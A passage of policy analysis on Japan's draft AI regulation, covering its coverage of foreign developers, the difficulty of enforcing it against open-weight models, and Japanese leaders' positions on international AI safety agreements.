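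OpenAI's Japanese arm and the Tokyo company Sakana AI both have a commercial interest in the answer, and the government has kept their submissions confidential. Still, large developers already face duties in California and the European Union. Answering questions from Tokyo as well would add little work, and the outline includes commitments to fit Japan's rules to those abroad and to protect trade secrets. A major company seems unlikely to give up the Japanese market over that. A rule that made companies wait for Japanese approval would be a stronger deterrent, but the outline doesn't contain one.

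Japanese developers have a different worry. SB Intuitions told the group that if the rules didn't cover foreign services, the domestic companies that followed them would bear an unfair share of the burden. The outline therefore covers any foreign service with a certain level of use in Japan. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will probably comply, since they all sent representatives to the hearing and have business in Japan to protect.

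Regulation would work much less well for an open-weight model whose developer has no business in Japan. Japan would have nobody it could fine, and the developer could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The working group has listed open-weight models whose developers are unknown among its unsolved problems.

In a speech near Tokyo on 12 June 2026, Taira called for global rules that include China. Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026) presents this as a warning that Japan's strategy of being the friendliest country for AI cannot by itself balance innovation with safety. He is right that China has to be included, because rules among Japan's allies would not bind Chinese developers of open-weight models. But such an agreement could take many years, and Japan has not signed even some more modest texts. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit,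 stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reports that at a meeting hosted by France in November, Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety and said Japan was reviewing its law, but did not sign the closing document.
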